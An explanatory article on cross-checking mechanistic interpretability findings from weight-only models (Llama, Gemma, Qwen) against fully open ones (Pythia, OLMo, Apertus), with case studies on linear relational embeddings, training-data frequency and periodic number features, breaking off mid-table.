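# Cross-checking interpretability findings from weight-only models against fully open model families

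## The two kinds of release and what a cross-check is

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that explains how language models behave by examining their internal computations. Researchers look for mechanisms, which are internal structures shown to contribute to a behaviour, such as a single direction in the model's activations or a few attention heads that pass information to one another. This requires access to the model's weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts, so researchers outside the large companies mostly study models that anyone can download. Many well-known findings come from three such families: Llama from Meta, Gemma from Google DeepMind and Qwen from Alibaba.

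The three companies publish finished models and a technical report but withhold the training data and the full recipe, so downloading the weights doesn't show how they were produced. The recipe is everything that produced the weights, including the data and their order, the architecture, the tokenizer (which cuts text into the short units, or tokens, that a model processes), the optimizer and the stages of training. Releases of this sort are weight-only, though developers usually call them "open-weight". A few organisations make fully open releases, which contain the weights, the training data, the code and the checkpoints (copies of the weights saved at intermediate points in training). Examples are Pythia, from the research group EleutherAI; OLMo, from the Allen Institute for AI; and Apertus, from EPFL, ETH Zurich and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre.

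A cross-check tests a finding from a weight-only model on a fully open one. Researchers do this to learn whether the mechanism is common to language models broadly or comes from one company's way of training them. If the open model has the mechanism too, they also try to trace it to a point in training or a kind of data.

### Looking inside a transformer

All the models concerned are transformers, which turn each token of their input into a vector, a long list of numbers, and pass the vectors through a stack of layers. The smaller model in *Apertus* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) is typical, with 8 billion parameters, 32 layers and vectors of 4,096 numbers. Each layer has an attention part, which moves information between positions in the text, and a feed-forward part (MLP), which works on each position separately. Each part adds its output to the vector instead of replacing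 it. In OLMo 2, a layer first computes h = x + RMSNorm(Attention(x)), where x is the incoming vector and RMSNorm rescales its input, and then adds the rescaled MLP output to h (Walsh, Soldaini and colleagues, *2 OLMo 2 Furious*, 2025). Researchers can read the vector after any layer, and its values are the model's activations.

The attention part consists of heads that work in parallel, 32 per layer in the smaller Apertus model and 1,024 in all. For each token, a head divides a total weight of 1 among that token and the earlier ones, then copies information from each in proportion to its weight. Some heads have functions that are easy to describe. A previous-token head puts most of its weight on the token just before the current one. An induction head finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and raises the probability of the token that followed it. Induction heads rely on previous-token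 heads, and together they form a circuit, which is a set of components and connections that carries out one task.

A direction is a vector in activation space that tracks some property of the text or the answer, such as whether the text is in French. A common way to find one is to average the activations over texts with the property and subtract the average over texts without it.

A probe is a simple classifier, usually linear, that predicts a property from a model's activations. It computes σ(w·h + b), where h is the activation vector, w and b are fitted on labelled examples, and σ converts the result into a probability. If the probe works on examples outside its training set, the activations contain information about the property, but the model may not use it.

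Steering tests whether the model uses a direction. The researcher adds a multiple of that direction to the activations while the model runs and watches whether the output changes as predicted. Ablation does the reverse, removing a direction or disabling a head.

Patching is more targeted. The researcher runs the model on two prompts that differ in one respect, copies the activation at one location from the first run into the second, and checks whether the second run's answer changes to match the first's. If it does, that location carried the information that decided the answer.

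None of these techniques requires the training data, and repeating one on another model can be quick. *CircuitKIT* (2026), a toolkit for finding circuits, tested one algorithm on six model families, including Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Pythia, without tuning it for any of them. Each run took between 86 and 366 seconds. The models were small, with at most 2.8 billion parameters, but easier probing and patching is clearly not the reason to use fully open models.

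### The stages of training

In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token in text. This stage takes most of the computing budget, 90 to 95% of it for OLMo 2, according to Walsh and colleagues. Their 7-billion-parameter model trained on 3.9 trillion tokens at this stage, more than 95% of them from the web. Midtraining uses the remaining 5 to 10% of the budget on a smaller, curated mixture of the best web pages, academic papers, question-and-answer threads, and synthetic mathematics problems meant to correct weaknesses from pretraining. During midtraining, the size of each weight update shrinks to zero. For the 7B model, the team ran midtraining three times, each time on 50 billion tokens in a different random order, and averaged the resulting weights. OLMo 3 adds a further stage on long documents. The result of these stages is a base model.

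The OLMo documentation shows that a base model may be trained on more than raw text. The midtraining pool for OLMo 2 contains 17 billion tokens of instruction data, and Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) report in *Olmo 3* that they deliberately put instructions and written-out reasoning into midtraining to prepare the model for later stages. A mechanism that looks like a product of chat training may therefore appear in a base model because similar data was already in its pretraining mix. Outsiders can rarely check this for a weight-only model. For example, the Qwen team states in *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) that a second pretraining stage of about 5 trillion tokens had a larger share of science, code, reasoning and synthetic text, but outsiders cannot inspect that text.

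Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. The clearest public account comes from Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024), in *Tülu 3*, whose procedure OLMo 2 and OLMo 3 largely follow. It begins with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to imitate example answers; the Tülu 3 mixture has 939,344 prompts. Direct preference optimization (DPO) comes next and uses pairs of answers to the same prompt, one preferred and one rejected. Training pushes up the quantity

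log σ( β log[π(y₊|x) / π₀(y₊|x)] − β log[π(y₋|x) / π₀(y₋|x)] )

where x is the prompt, y₊ the preferred and y₋ the rejected answer, π the probability under the model in training, π₀ the probability under a frozen copy from before the stage, and β a constant that governs how strongly the frozen copy holds the model back. In words, the preferred answer should gain probability relative to the rejected one. The Tülu team also divided each term by the length of the answer, to counter the usual bias towards long ones. Their 8B model learned from 271,409 pairs.

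The last stage is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). The model responds to prompts whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics questions or instructions to write exactly three paragraphs, and receives a fixed reward for each answer that passes.

Other developers depart from this sequence. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) explains that Meta chose several rounds of SFT and DPO over more complex reinforcement learning for Llama 3.1. The *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) says that Google pretrained Gemma 3 by distillation, in which the model learned to match the probabilities a teacher model gave to 256 sampled tokens at each position. The smaller Qwen3 models also learned from larger ones, in post-training. The training of a weight-only model can therefore involve a second model that has its own training recipe.

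### What the developers publish

| Release | Weights | Training data | Training code | Checkpoints during pretraining | Checkpoints by stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 8B, 70B, 405B | no | no | no | base and Instruct only |
| Gemma 3 | 1B to 27B | no | no | no | base and instruction-tuned only |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 235B | no | no | no | base and final for some sizes; no base for the 32B |
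| Pythia | 70M to 12B | yes, in exact order | yes | 154 per model | none; pretraining only |
| OLMo 2 | 1B to 32B | yes, all stages | yes | yes | base, SFT, DPO, final |
| OLMo 3 | 7B, 32B | yes, all stages | yes | yes | every stage |
| Apertus | 8B, 70B | yes, through scripts that rebuild it | yes | yes | base and Instruct |
| Tülu 3 | 8B, 70B, 405B | post-training only | post-training only | no | SFT, DPO, RLVR |

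Lambert and colleagues call Tülu 3 fully open, but that is true only of its post-training. They publish the prompts, the preference pairs, the code and a checkpoint after each of SFT, DPO and RLVR, but they started from the base weights of Llama 3.1. A researcher who finds a direction in the final Tülu model can establish which of the three stages introduced it and then search that stage's data. If the direction is already in the base model, the researcher cannot trace it further, because Meta has not published the pretraining corpus of some 15 trillion tokens. Tülu 3 is still useful for comparisons, since Llama Instruct has the same base with different post-training, and OLMo 2 Instruct has much the same post-training on a different base.

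### General and recipe-specific mechanisms

A mechanism is general if it appears under many different recipes, and recipe-specific if it appears only when a particular ingredient is present, such as a type of document in midtraining, a stage of post-training or a detail of the architecture.

Weight-only models do provide some evidence about which of the two a mechanism is, because a structure found in Llama, Gemma and Qwen has been produced by three companies with different data and methods. The strength of that evidence depends on how much the three recipes overlap, which outsiders cannot measure. Fully open models have overlaps too, but outsiders can see them. For example, OLMo 2 takes its vocabulary from a tokenizer that OpenAI built for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and OpenAI's GPT-4o graded the answers behind Tülu 3's preference pairs. Every model in the table is also a transformer, so a mechanism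 that is general across the table may not extend to other architectures. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) reports that researchers have applied steering and circuit analysis to other architectures, such as Mamba and RWKV, "with varying success".

Weights alone don't show when a mechanism arose or which data caused it. Llama 3.1 provides two snapshots for timing, the base model and the Instruct model. A mechanism found only in the Instruct model arose sometime during the alternating rounds of SFT and DPO, while one already in the base model arose sometime during pretraining. Pythia provides a much finer record. In *Pythia*, Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023) saved each model at steps 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 512, and at every thousandth step of a run of about 143,000. They used these checkpoints to date a change in how models use facts. After step 65,000, models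 with at least 2.8 billion parameters began to do better on tasks whose key terms appeared more often in the training data. This correlation was absent at earlier checkpoints and largely absent in smaller models.

Developers' summaries of their training data are too coarse to show what caused a model's behavior. Meta describes the Llama mixture as roughly 50% general knowledge, 25% mathematics and reasoning, 17% code and 8% multilingual text, but these percentages don't identify the text from which a model learned something. Pythia's tools reconstruct the exact batch of text behind any training step, and they also let researchers test causes by experiment. Biderman and colleagues reran the last 7% of training, and in another version the last 21%, after changing the text so that most pronouns were feminine. The retrained models scored lower on a targeted measure of gender bias. Because the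 data were otherwise the same, the changed pronouns caused the drop. Comparing checkpoints over time could only have suggested this. Nobody outside Meta can rerun the end of Llama's pretraining with one thing changed.

Fully open models have generally been less capable than weight-only models. Pythia was pretrained on about 300 billion tokens of mostly English text, compared with 36 trillion tokens in 119 languages for Qwen3. On MATH, a benchmark of competition problems, Ettinger and colleagues measured 36.2 for the 70B Apertus Instruct model, 49.2 for OLMo 2 at 32B and 80.2 for Qwen 2.5 at 32B. If a mechanism for mathematical reasoning appears in Qwen but not in Apertus, the training recipe may be responsible, or Apertus may be too weak at mathematics to have developed it. The gap has narrowed for the newest models (OLMo 3.1 Think reached 96.2, Qwen3 32B 95.4), so the meaning of a failed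 cross-check depends a good deal on which open model is used.

### Four levels of replication

"The finding replicated" can mean several things, and a standard example from circuit research helps to separate them. A competent model continues "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary".

The weakest claim is that two models show the same behaviour, such as both outputting "Mary". They may compute that answer in different ways. Behavioural scores are also noisy, even under a fixed training recipe. When Lambert and colleagues repeated the SFT stage of their 70B model with three random seeds, the average benchmark scores were 70.0, 71.8 and 72.6, so a two-point gap between different models may mean very little.

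A stronger claim is that probes can decode the same information from both models, in this case which of the two names occurs twice. Researchers normally fit a new probe for each model, because separately trained models do not share a coordinate system for their activations. If both probes succeed, both models represent the fact, but this does not show whether either model uses it.

The next kind of match is that an intervention has the same effect in both models. Suppose a researcher patches in activations from a version of the sentence in which Mary gives the drink, and both models switch their answer to "John". The information then causally affects the answer in both. The comparison is rarely this clean, because the best layer and steering strength differ between models, and a researcher who tries enough settings on the second model will tend to find one that works.

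The most demanding claim is that both models use the same circuit, with matching components connected in matching ways. In *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, Trott (2025) points out that the numbering of heads is arbitrary, so the first head of layer 3 may do different jobs in two models even if their architecture and data are identical. He proposes five respects in which components might correspond: their function, when they emerge in training, their position in the network, their relations to other components, and the region they occupy in weight or activation space. Components must at least match in function. Outsiders can compare when components emerge only if developers release training checkpoints.

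Trott tried the scheme on previous-token heads in four small sizes of Pythia, with nine random seeds each. He scored every head by its average attention to the preceding token,

R = (1/(n − 1)) · Σ A(i, i − 1), summed over i from 2 to n,

where n is the number of tokens in the sentence and A(i, j) is the attention from token i to token j. Timing matched closely. Such heads emerged around step 1,000, after some 2 billion tokens, and one curve with training step as its only input accounted for 95% of the variation in the highest score across all seeds and sizes. Position matched less well, particularly between sizes. Even the strong half of this result is about where heads direct their attention, which, as Trott acknowledges, does not by itself establish what they do.

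Circuits can also differ within a single model. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) used 32 variants of four standard tasks, including the Mary-and-John task, to test whether a circuit found on one variant also explained the model's behaviour on another. In 86 of 136 pairs of variants, the circuit from one variant explained behaviour on the other, but not the reverse. The overlap between two circuits, measured as shared connections divided by all connections in either circuit, poorly predicted whether they transferred. Median overlap was 0.54 for pairs that transferred both ways and 0.45 for pairs that did not transfer at all. A cross-check of circuits therefore has to use the same prompts on both models, or an effect of wording can be mistaken for a difference between training recipes.

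## Linear encoding of facts, explained by counting the training data

Language models store many facts, such as the fact that Miles Davis played the trumpet. Researchers write these facts as triples of a subject (Miles Davis), a relation (plays the instrument) and an object (trumpet). *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models* (Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2023) found that for some relations, the model's computation from subject to object is close to linear. For other relations, the model answers just as correctly but the computation is not linear. Other researchers later used OLMo's public training data to look for the reason.

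Unlike in a standard cross-check, the original finding came mostly from a model with public data. Hernandez and colleagues ran their main experiments on GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter EleutherAI model trained on the Pile, a corpus anyone can search. They then repeated them on two weight-only models, GPT-2-XL and LLaMA-13B. The same relations tended to be linear in all three. GPT-J's ranking of relations by how well a linear map fitted them had a correlation of 0.85 with GPT-2-XL's and 0.71 with LLaMA-13B's. So there was already some evidence that the mechanism is general, and OLMo was useful mainly for explaining it.

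### A relation as a linear map

Take the prompt "Miles Davis plays the". Let s be the activation vector at the last token of the name, read from one of the earlier or middle layers. Let o be the vector at the end of the prompt after the final layer, from which the model computes its next word. Many layers of attention and MLP lie between the two, so o is a complicated function F of s. The claim is that for some relations a much simpler formula comes close:

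o ≈ Ws + b

Here W is a matrix and b a vector, and both stay the same for every subject of the relation. Hernandez and colleagues derived them from the model itself instead of training a probe. For a given subject, they computed the Jacobian of F, a matrix that records how much each number in o changes when each number in s changes slightly. They did this for eight subjects and averaged:

W = mean of J(sᵢ)

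b = mean of [F(sᵢ) − J(sᵢ)sᵢ]

where J(sᵢ) is the Jacobian at the i-th subject. The resulting map is a linear relational embedding, or LRE. The team found that W underestimated how far o moves between subjects, so they multiplied Ws by a constant, 2.25 for GPT-J.

They scored each map in two ways. Faithfulness is the share of new subjects for which Ws + b leads to the same next word as the full model. If the model answers "trumpet" for Miles Davis, the map must also give "trumpet". Causality tests whether the map can be run backwards to change the answer. The model says that Cat Stevens plays the guitar, so the researcher takes the difference between the "guitar" and "trumpet" output vectors and uses the inverse of W to compute the matching change in the subject vector:

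Δs = W⁻¹(o′ − o)

The researcher adds Δs to the vector for Miles Davis and runs the remaining layers as usual. The edit succeeds if the model's top prediction becomes "guitar". In practice, the team used an approximate inverse that ignores the weakest components of W, which are mostly noise. Only the second score tests whether the model uses the information, just as steering tests this and probing does not.

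For 48% of the 47 relations, the map's output matched GPT-J's on most subjects, but results varied widely between relations. Faithfulness was 92% and causality 99% for a country's largest city, compared with 41% and 27% for a star's constellation. For a company's chief executive, no linear method the team tried exceeded 6% faithfulness, even though it tested only companies for which GPT-J gave the right name.

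Hernandez and colleagues noticed that the worst relations had names of people or companies as answers, and suggested that the set of possible answers might be too large to encode linearly at one layer. Their dataset has 968 different fathers but only 24 capital cities. Constellations don't fit this explanation. The dataset has 31 of them, about as many as it has native languages, and native language had a causality score of 87%.

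### Counting facts in the training data

In *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025) asked why a linear map fits over 80% of entities in one relation and under 30% in another. They suspected that the difference came from how often each fact appeared in the training data. To test this, they used the dataset's 25 factual relations except for the continent of a landmark, which they dropped because 74% of its answers were Antarctica. The relations contained 10,488 distinct subjects and objects.

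They counted how often each subject appeared together with its object, since an earlier study had found this to be a good proxy for how often a text states the fact. They studied GPT-J and two first-generation OLMo models, with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters. For OLMo, they could reconstruct the training batches from Dolma, the Allen Institute's open corpus. They searched about 2 trillion tokens, which took roughly a day on 900 processors, and counted a co-occurrence whenever both terms fell within the same training sequence. For GPT-J, they had no record of the batches, so they counted over whole documents in the Pile. This makes little difference, since the two methods gave counts that correlated at 0.99 on OLMo.

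Because they knew the order of the data, they could also count the co-occurrences a model had seen by any given checkpoint. They fitted linear maps at eight OLMo checkpoints, from 41 billion to 2 trillion tokens. They relied mainly on the causality score because faithfulness is misleading early in training, when a model may give the same word for almost every subject and a map can match it by giving that word too.

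A relation's average co-occurrence count correlated with its causality score at 0.82. The correlations were weaker for counts of subjects alone (0.66) and objects alone (0.59). Average causality exceeded 0.9 once a relation's average co-occurrence count passed about 1,000 in OLMo-7B, 2,000 in GPT-J and 4,000 in OLMo-1B. Some relations below these thresholds were also linear, so the thresholds are better read as counts above which a linear map is very likely than as minimum requirements.

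The checkpoints rule out the explanation that linear maps depend only on how long a model has trained. Relations whose counts were already high at 41 billion tokens, about 2% of the way through training, were very likely to have a good linear map by then.

Frequency also helps explain the constellation result. Stars and their constellations co-occurred only about 21 times on average in Dolma. OLMo-7B still named the right constellation 84% of the time when given five examples in the prompt, but its causality score was 44%. A model can evidently learn rare facts well enough to state them without encoding them in this linear form. Such cases were unusual, and in the final model causality and accuracy differed by 11 percentage points or less on average.

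### Estimating undisclosed training data

If frequency predicts how linear a relation is, linearity might also predict frequency. Merullo and colleagues trained a random forest regression with 100 decision trees to estimate how often a term appears in the training data. Its inputs were the linear map's scores, the language model's accuracy, and the probability the language model gives to the correct answer. They always tested the regression on relations they had not used to train it.

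Within OLMo-7B, about 70% of the estimates for objects were within a factor of ten of the true count. The average error was 2.1 on a natural-log scale, or a factor of about 8. Without the linear-map scores, it was 4.2, or a factor of about 67. A model's confidence in its answers is therefore a poor predictor of how often a term appeared in its training data, and adding the linear-map scores improves the prediction considerably.

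The harder test was to fit the regression on one model and apply it to another with different training data. The team treated GPT-J's training corpus, the Pile, as unknown, estimated its counts with the regression fitted on OLMo, and then checked the estimates against the actual counts. They also did the reverse. The percentages below are the share of estimates within a factor of ten of the true count.

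| Inputs to the regression | Objects, OLMo to GPT-J | Objects, GPT-J to OLMo | Co-occurrences, OLMo to GPT-J | Co-occurrences, GPT-J to OLMo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear-map scores | 65% | 49% | 76% | 68% |
| Probability and accuracy only | 42% | 41% | 66% | 60% |
| None (always guess the average) | 31% | 41% | 57% | 67% |

The results for objects are encouraging in one direction but modest in the other. The high percentages for co-occurrences are less impressive than they seem, because most of those counts are close together, so guessing the average is already right more than half the time.

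Individual estimates can be far off. For Australia, the regression predicted 2,986,989 occurrences in the Pile, and the true count was 3,582,602. For the constellation Boötes, it predicted 974,550, and the true count was 2,817. For Princess Diana, it predicted 5,826 when the subject was Prince William and 131 when it was Prince Harry, although the true count is 27,094 in both cases. It is therefore better to average the estimates over many subjects.

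Researchers can use this method to estimate roughly whether a weight-only model such as Llama 3.1 was trained on a lot of text about a subject or very little. Merullo and colleagues give the example of checking for Java code. The method can't show that a particular book or website was in the data, and it needs the total number of training tokens to scale its estimates, though Meta and Alibaba publish those totals. More seriously, the only successful transfer was between two models of similar size, with 6 and 7 billion parameters. The threshold for OLMo-1B was four times that for OLMo-7B, so a regression fitted on a 7B model could be badly miscalibrated for a 70B model. The team say they cannot guarantee the method in settings they did not test. Researchers can measure its error only on models with public training data, so they need fully open releases to judge how far to trust it elsewhere.

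### Whether frequency is the cause

Merullo and colleagues state that their evidence does not support causal claims, because they could not afford to pretrain a model again with different counts. They studied three models, two from the same family. They cite a proof by Jiang and colleagues (2024) that certain frequency conditions, together with the way gradient descent works, encourage linear representations, which gives some theoretical support for a causal link. But relations that are common in text also differ from rare ones in other ways. For example, the relation between countries and their capitals is common, but it also has a small set of answers and appears in many kinds of document.

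Models also recall frequent facts better. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) compared fact counts with recall at six OLMo checkpoints. After about 1.7 trillion tokens, the logarithm of a fact's frequency correlated at 0.93 with the probability that the model recalled it correctly. Frequency could therefore improve recall, which could then lead to linear encoding, or frequency could lead to each separately. The constellation relation shows that recall is not sufficient for a linear map, but it is only one case.

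A later study of a newer model found a weaker link. In *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation*, Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues (2026) fitted linear maps for 28 relations in OLMo 3 7B and counted terms in its published training mixes. Co-occurrence correlated with faithfulness at only 0.46. Object counts correlated more strongly, at 0.57, and subject counts hardly at all, at 0.14. In Merullo and colleagues' data, co-occurrence was the best predictor and object counts were the worst.

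The design changed along with the model, so this isn't a clean failure to replicate. Rohweder and colleagues used faithfulness instead of causality, ranks instead of raw values, and whole documents instead of training sequences. They also included the continents of landmarks, which Merullo and colleagues had excluded, and associations such as a first name's typical religion, which text rarely states as a fact. Merullo and colleagues had found a correlation of only 0.42 for eight commonsense relations, where how often two words appear together is a poor measure of how often a text expresses the idea. All the data are public, so it would be easy to find out how much of the drop comes from the choice of relations and scores. For now, 0.82 looks like the upper end of what frequency can explain.

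Rohweder and colleagues prefer a different explanation, that a relation is linear when the subject's vector already makes the answer prominent. They tested this with what they call the entity lens. They put an entity into the neutral prompt "{} is known for" and used averaged Jacobians from other entities of the same type to convert the entity's vector into a ranking of possible next words. They then looked up the rank of the model's answer to the relation, such as "Paris" for France and the capital relation. The lens isn't given the relation, but its scores correlated with faithfulness at 0.74 in OLMo 3. On this account, the linear map for fathers fails (7% faithfulness) because few people are known for who their father was.

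They also showed that the matrix W is less specific to its relation than the original method suggests. They chose 22 countries whose capital is not their largest city and for which OLMo 3 knew both cities. The linear map for capitals gave the right city for 12 of them. When they replaced its Ws with Ws from the largest-city relation and kept b, the map still gave 12 correct capitals. With b alone, it gave none. The term b seems to carry most of the information about which question is being asked, while Ws seems to supply general information about the country.

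Frequency may help explain prominence. "Paris" could be prominent in the vector for France because text often mentions the two together. Consistent with this, the maps for capitals in the same experiment succeeded on 7 of 9 well-known countries from the original dataset but on only 5 of 13 added ones, which are rarer in text. The evidence for prominence is correlational too, as Rohweder and colleagues acknowledge.

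They repeated the lens test on six other models and found a positive correlation in all of them, including Gemma 2 9B (0.69), Mistral 7B (0.66), Pythia 6.9B (0.50) and GPT-J (0.43). That is good evidence that the pattern doesn't depend on one training recipe. The strength of the correlation is less certain. In Qwen3 8B it ranged from 0.24 to 0.73 depending on the wording of the neutral prompt. The original prompt gave 0.34. After noticing unusually large activations at the first position, they added a line break to the start of the prompt and reported the new result, 0.66.

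### How much depends on the measurement

Both scores check only the first token of an answer, so differences between tokenizers can produce false results. In OLMo 3, the linear maps for presidents' birth and election years at first scored 100%. Rohweder and colleagues found that the tokenizer makes the space before a number a separate token, so the scores only showed that the map and the model both produced a space. Correcting this lowered the scores to 74% and 79%. Leaving the error in would have lowered their main correlation from 0.74 to 0.42. Hernandez and colleagues had to exclude the same two relations for LLaMA-13B because its tokenizer splits years into digits, so nearly every answer began with 1. Universities cause a similar problem, since OLMo 3's answer begins with "University" for 54 of 91 people, and a map can match that word without encoding anything about where the person studied.

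The Jacobian method may also miss linear structure. In *Relational Linear Properties in Language Models*, Valer, Gresele and colleagues (2026) instead trained a linear probe to reproduce the model's answer probabilities from its activations on the text, before it sees the question. They report that the probe uncovers linear properties that the Jacobian method misses. For the tense of a sentence, the probe's probabilities were very close to the model's own in Llama 3.1 8B (a divergence of 0.02, where 0 is a perfect match) and less close in Gemma 2 2B (0.23). The two models differ in size as well as recipe, so the gap has no obvious single cause. If the method affects which relations count as linear, the thresholds of 1,000 to 4,000 co-occurrences describe when Jacobian-based maps start to work well, and another method could give different thresholds.

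Separate evidence suggests that linear encoding matters for what a model can learn next. In *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It*, Mehri and Schütze (2026) took relations that a model already knew and gave each answer an arbitrary label. For example, if the label for Europe is "crab", the model should answer "crab" for Paris. They fine-tuned the model on some subjects without explaining the rule and tested it on others, such as Munich. Across 70 relations, models generalized better where a linear probe could read the original answer before fine-tuning, with correlations between 0.87 and 0.92 in all eleven models. The models included OLMo 3 7B and weight-only models from the Qwen and Gemma families.

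Mehri and Schütze checked whether frequency could explain this. After they controlled for how often the subjects occur in Dolma, the correlations were still 0.85 to 0.91. This is weak evidence for or against Merullo and colleagues' hypothesis, because the control leaves out the co-occurrence of subject and object, which was their strongest predictor. Dolma is also only a proxy for the real training data of most of the eleven models.

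### Changing the data

The direct way to settle the causal question is to change how often a model sees certain facts and measure the effect. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (2025) describes a related experiment on small transformers of two, five and nine layers, trained on text constructed so that true statements tend to occur near other true statements. The models quickly memorized the facts and then developed a linear encoding of whether a statement was true. Such text is evidently enough to produce a linear encoding in a small model. However, the experiment studied truth and did not vary how often each subject appeared with its object.

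Two other projects provide tools for a larger test. *LMEnt* (2025) is a set of models pretrained on a corpus in which every mention of an entity is labelled. Counts based on these labels should be more accurate than those of Rohweder and colleagues, who searched for exact names and so missed aliases. *Rewriting History* (2025) sets out a general procedure for experiments like Biderman and colleagues' pronoun test on Pythia. Researchers edit the batches that follow a saved checkpoint and rerun training from there, which avoids most of the computation that deterred Merullo and colleagues.

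Nobody appears to have published such an experiment on linear relational embeddings. The constellations would be a good place to start. The dataset has 362 stars, so raising their average count in Dolma from 21 to 1,000 would take around 350,000 additional short passages, which is very little text compared with 2 trillion tokens. If co-occurrence is the cause, OLMo-7B's causality score for that relation should rise from 44% towards 90%, while scores for relations whose counts stayed the same should barely change. Using a few fixed phrasings in one run and many different ones in another would also show whether the number of mentions is enough or the facts must also appear in varied contexts.

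## Number representations that agree on one test and differ on another

Language models represent whole numbers partly with periodic features, patterns in their vectors that repeat at a fixed interval as the numbers increase. The strongest repeat every 2, 5 or 10 numbers. A feature with period 2 distinguishes even numbers from odd ones, and one with period 10 tracks the last digit. Researchers have found these features in almost every model they have checked, whether weight-only or fully open, so they look like a general mechanism. Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Convergent Evolution*, found that this conclusion holds on an easy test but not on a harder one.

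### Periodic features and addition

The easiest place to look is a model's embeddings, the vectors it assigns to tokens before the first layer. Llama 3's tokenizer has a single token for every integer from 0 to 999, so each has its own embedding e(n). A Fourier transform measures how strongly the embeddings vary at each frequency ν:

F(ν) = (1/√N) · Σ e(n) · exp(−2πiνn), summed over n from 0 to N − 1

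Here N is the number of integers, and a pattern with period T has frequency 1/T. The power at a frequency ν is the squared length of F(ν). A spike at period 10 means the power at ν = 1/10 is much higher than at nearby frequencies.

Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, fine-tuned GPT-2-XL to add numbers up to 260, reaching 99.74% accuracy. They found spikes in the Fourier spectrum at periods 2, 2.5, 5 and 10, then tested the effect of filtering out parts of the spectrum. Removing the short periods from the attention outputs lowered accuracy to 78%, with wrong answers off by less than 6. Removing the long periods from the MLP outputs lowered accuracy to 36%, and the errors were typically 10, 50 or 100, leaving the last digit correct. The long periods seem to give the rough size of the answer and the short ones its exact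 value. They saw the same periods in GPT-J and Microsoft's Phi-2, which they prompted with examples instead of fine-tuning.

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, compared a weight-only model, Llama 3.1 8B, with the fully open Pythia-6.9B and with GPT-J. They modelled the activation for a number a as

h(a) ≈ C · [a, cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T) for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100]

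where C is a fitted matrix. This shape is a generalized helix, because it combines circles with a straight line. To test it, they patched the fitted vector into the model in place of the real activation. In GPT-J, the fitted vector raised the model's score for the correct sum by 7.21, compared with 8.34 for the real activation. The helix also did well in Pythia and Llama.

Results for the answer varied more across the three models. Kantamneni and Tegmark proposed that a model rotates the helices for a and b to produce a helix for a + b, but this answer helix had a weaker effect in Llama than in the other two. They suspect that Llama also uses other algorithms, perhaps because of its gated MLPs, in which one set of values scales another. Llama's training data and tokenizer differ too, so the comparison can't identify the cause.

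Spikes are also somewhat fragile evidence. In GPT-J, the period-2 spike was prominent when Kantamneni and Tegmark analysed 360 numbers and disappeared when they added one more. They kept period 2 in their model because the patching experiments supported it.

### Why a spike is not enough

If a model has a useful period-5 feature, a linear classifier should be able to read a number's remainder after division by 5 from its embedding. In the ideal case, two coordinates of the embedding are a cosine and a sine:

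| n | cos(2πn/5) | sin(2πn/5) |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 5, 10 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 1, 6, 11 | 0.31 | 0.95 |
| 2, 7, 12 | −0.81 | 0.59 |
| 3, 8, 13 | −0.81 | −0.59 |
| 4, 9, 14 | 0.31 | −0.95 |

These points are the corners of a pentagon, with one corner for each remainder, so a linear classifier separates them perfectly.

Real embeddings also vary for reasons unrelated to the remainder. Suppose this variation adds random noise with a standard deviation of 3 to each coordinate. The pentagon's corners are only 1 unit from its centre, so the groups would overlap heavily. Even the best linear classifier would then identify the right remainder less than 30% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. But over 1,000 numbers, the power at period 5 would still be more than 25 times the typical level at other frequencies, because the Fourier transform adds up the weak pattern across all 1,000 numbers, while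 the classifier uses only one number's vector at a time.

Fu and colleagues proved a general version of this. Let Φ be the total power at period T and its harmonics (T/2, T/3 and so on), and group the numbers by their remainder after division by T. Then

variance between the group averages = Φ / N

The spectrum therefore shows how far apart the averages are, but not how much the groups overlap. If Φ is zero, the averages are the same, so a probe that relies on differences between them cannot beat guessing. But a large Φ does not guarantee that a linear probe will work, because however large it is, there are embeddings on which no linear classifier beats guessing by more than a tiny margin.

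Their proof uses embeddings with a single coordinate. For T = 5, it is

e(n) = A · (n mod 5) + B · ⌊n/5⌋

where n mod 5 is the remainder and ⌊n/5⌋ is the number of whole fives in n. The power at period 5 depends on A but not on B. With A = 1 and B = 0.01, the first 25 integers (0 to 24) form tight clusters near 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4, and a linear classifier gets every remainder right. With A = 1 and B = 5, e(n) is simply n, and the remainders run 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 0, 1 and so on along the line. A linear classifier can cut the line into at most five stretches, one per remainder, so it gets at most 9 of the 25 right. A plain number line has no visible spike, because nearby frequencies are just as strong, but the noisy pentagon shows that a visible spike can mislead as well.

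### Which models pass which test

Fu and colleagues found spikes at periods 2, 5 and 10 in all eleven public model families they examined, including several that are not transformers, and in all the models they trained themselves. Even a plain count of how often each number appears in the training text has these spikes, presumably because people write round numbers more often.

They then trained linear probes to predict remainders and scored them with Cohen's κ:

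κ = (accuracy − 1/T) / (1 − 1/T)

This score is 0% for guessing and 100% for a perfect probe. In the table, "partly open" means that others can obtain most of the training text, but the developers did not publish a series of training checkpoints.

| Model | Type | Release | κ for division by 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, GPT-2 XL | transformer | weight-only | 99.9%, 99.4% |
| Llama 3.2 1B and 3B, Llama 3 8B | transformer | weight-only | 99.8% to 100% |
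| DeepSeek-V3 | transformer | weight-only | 99.9% |
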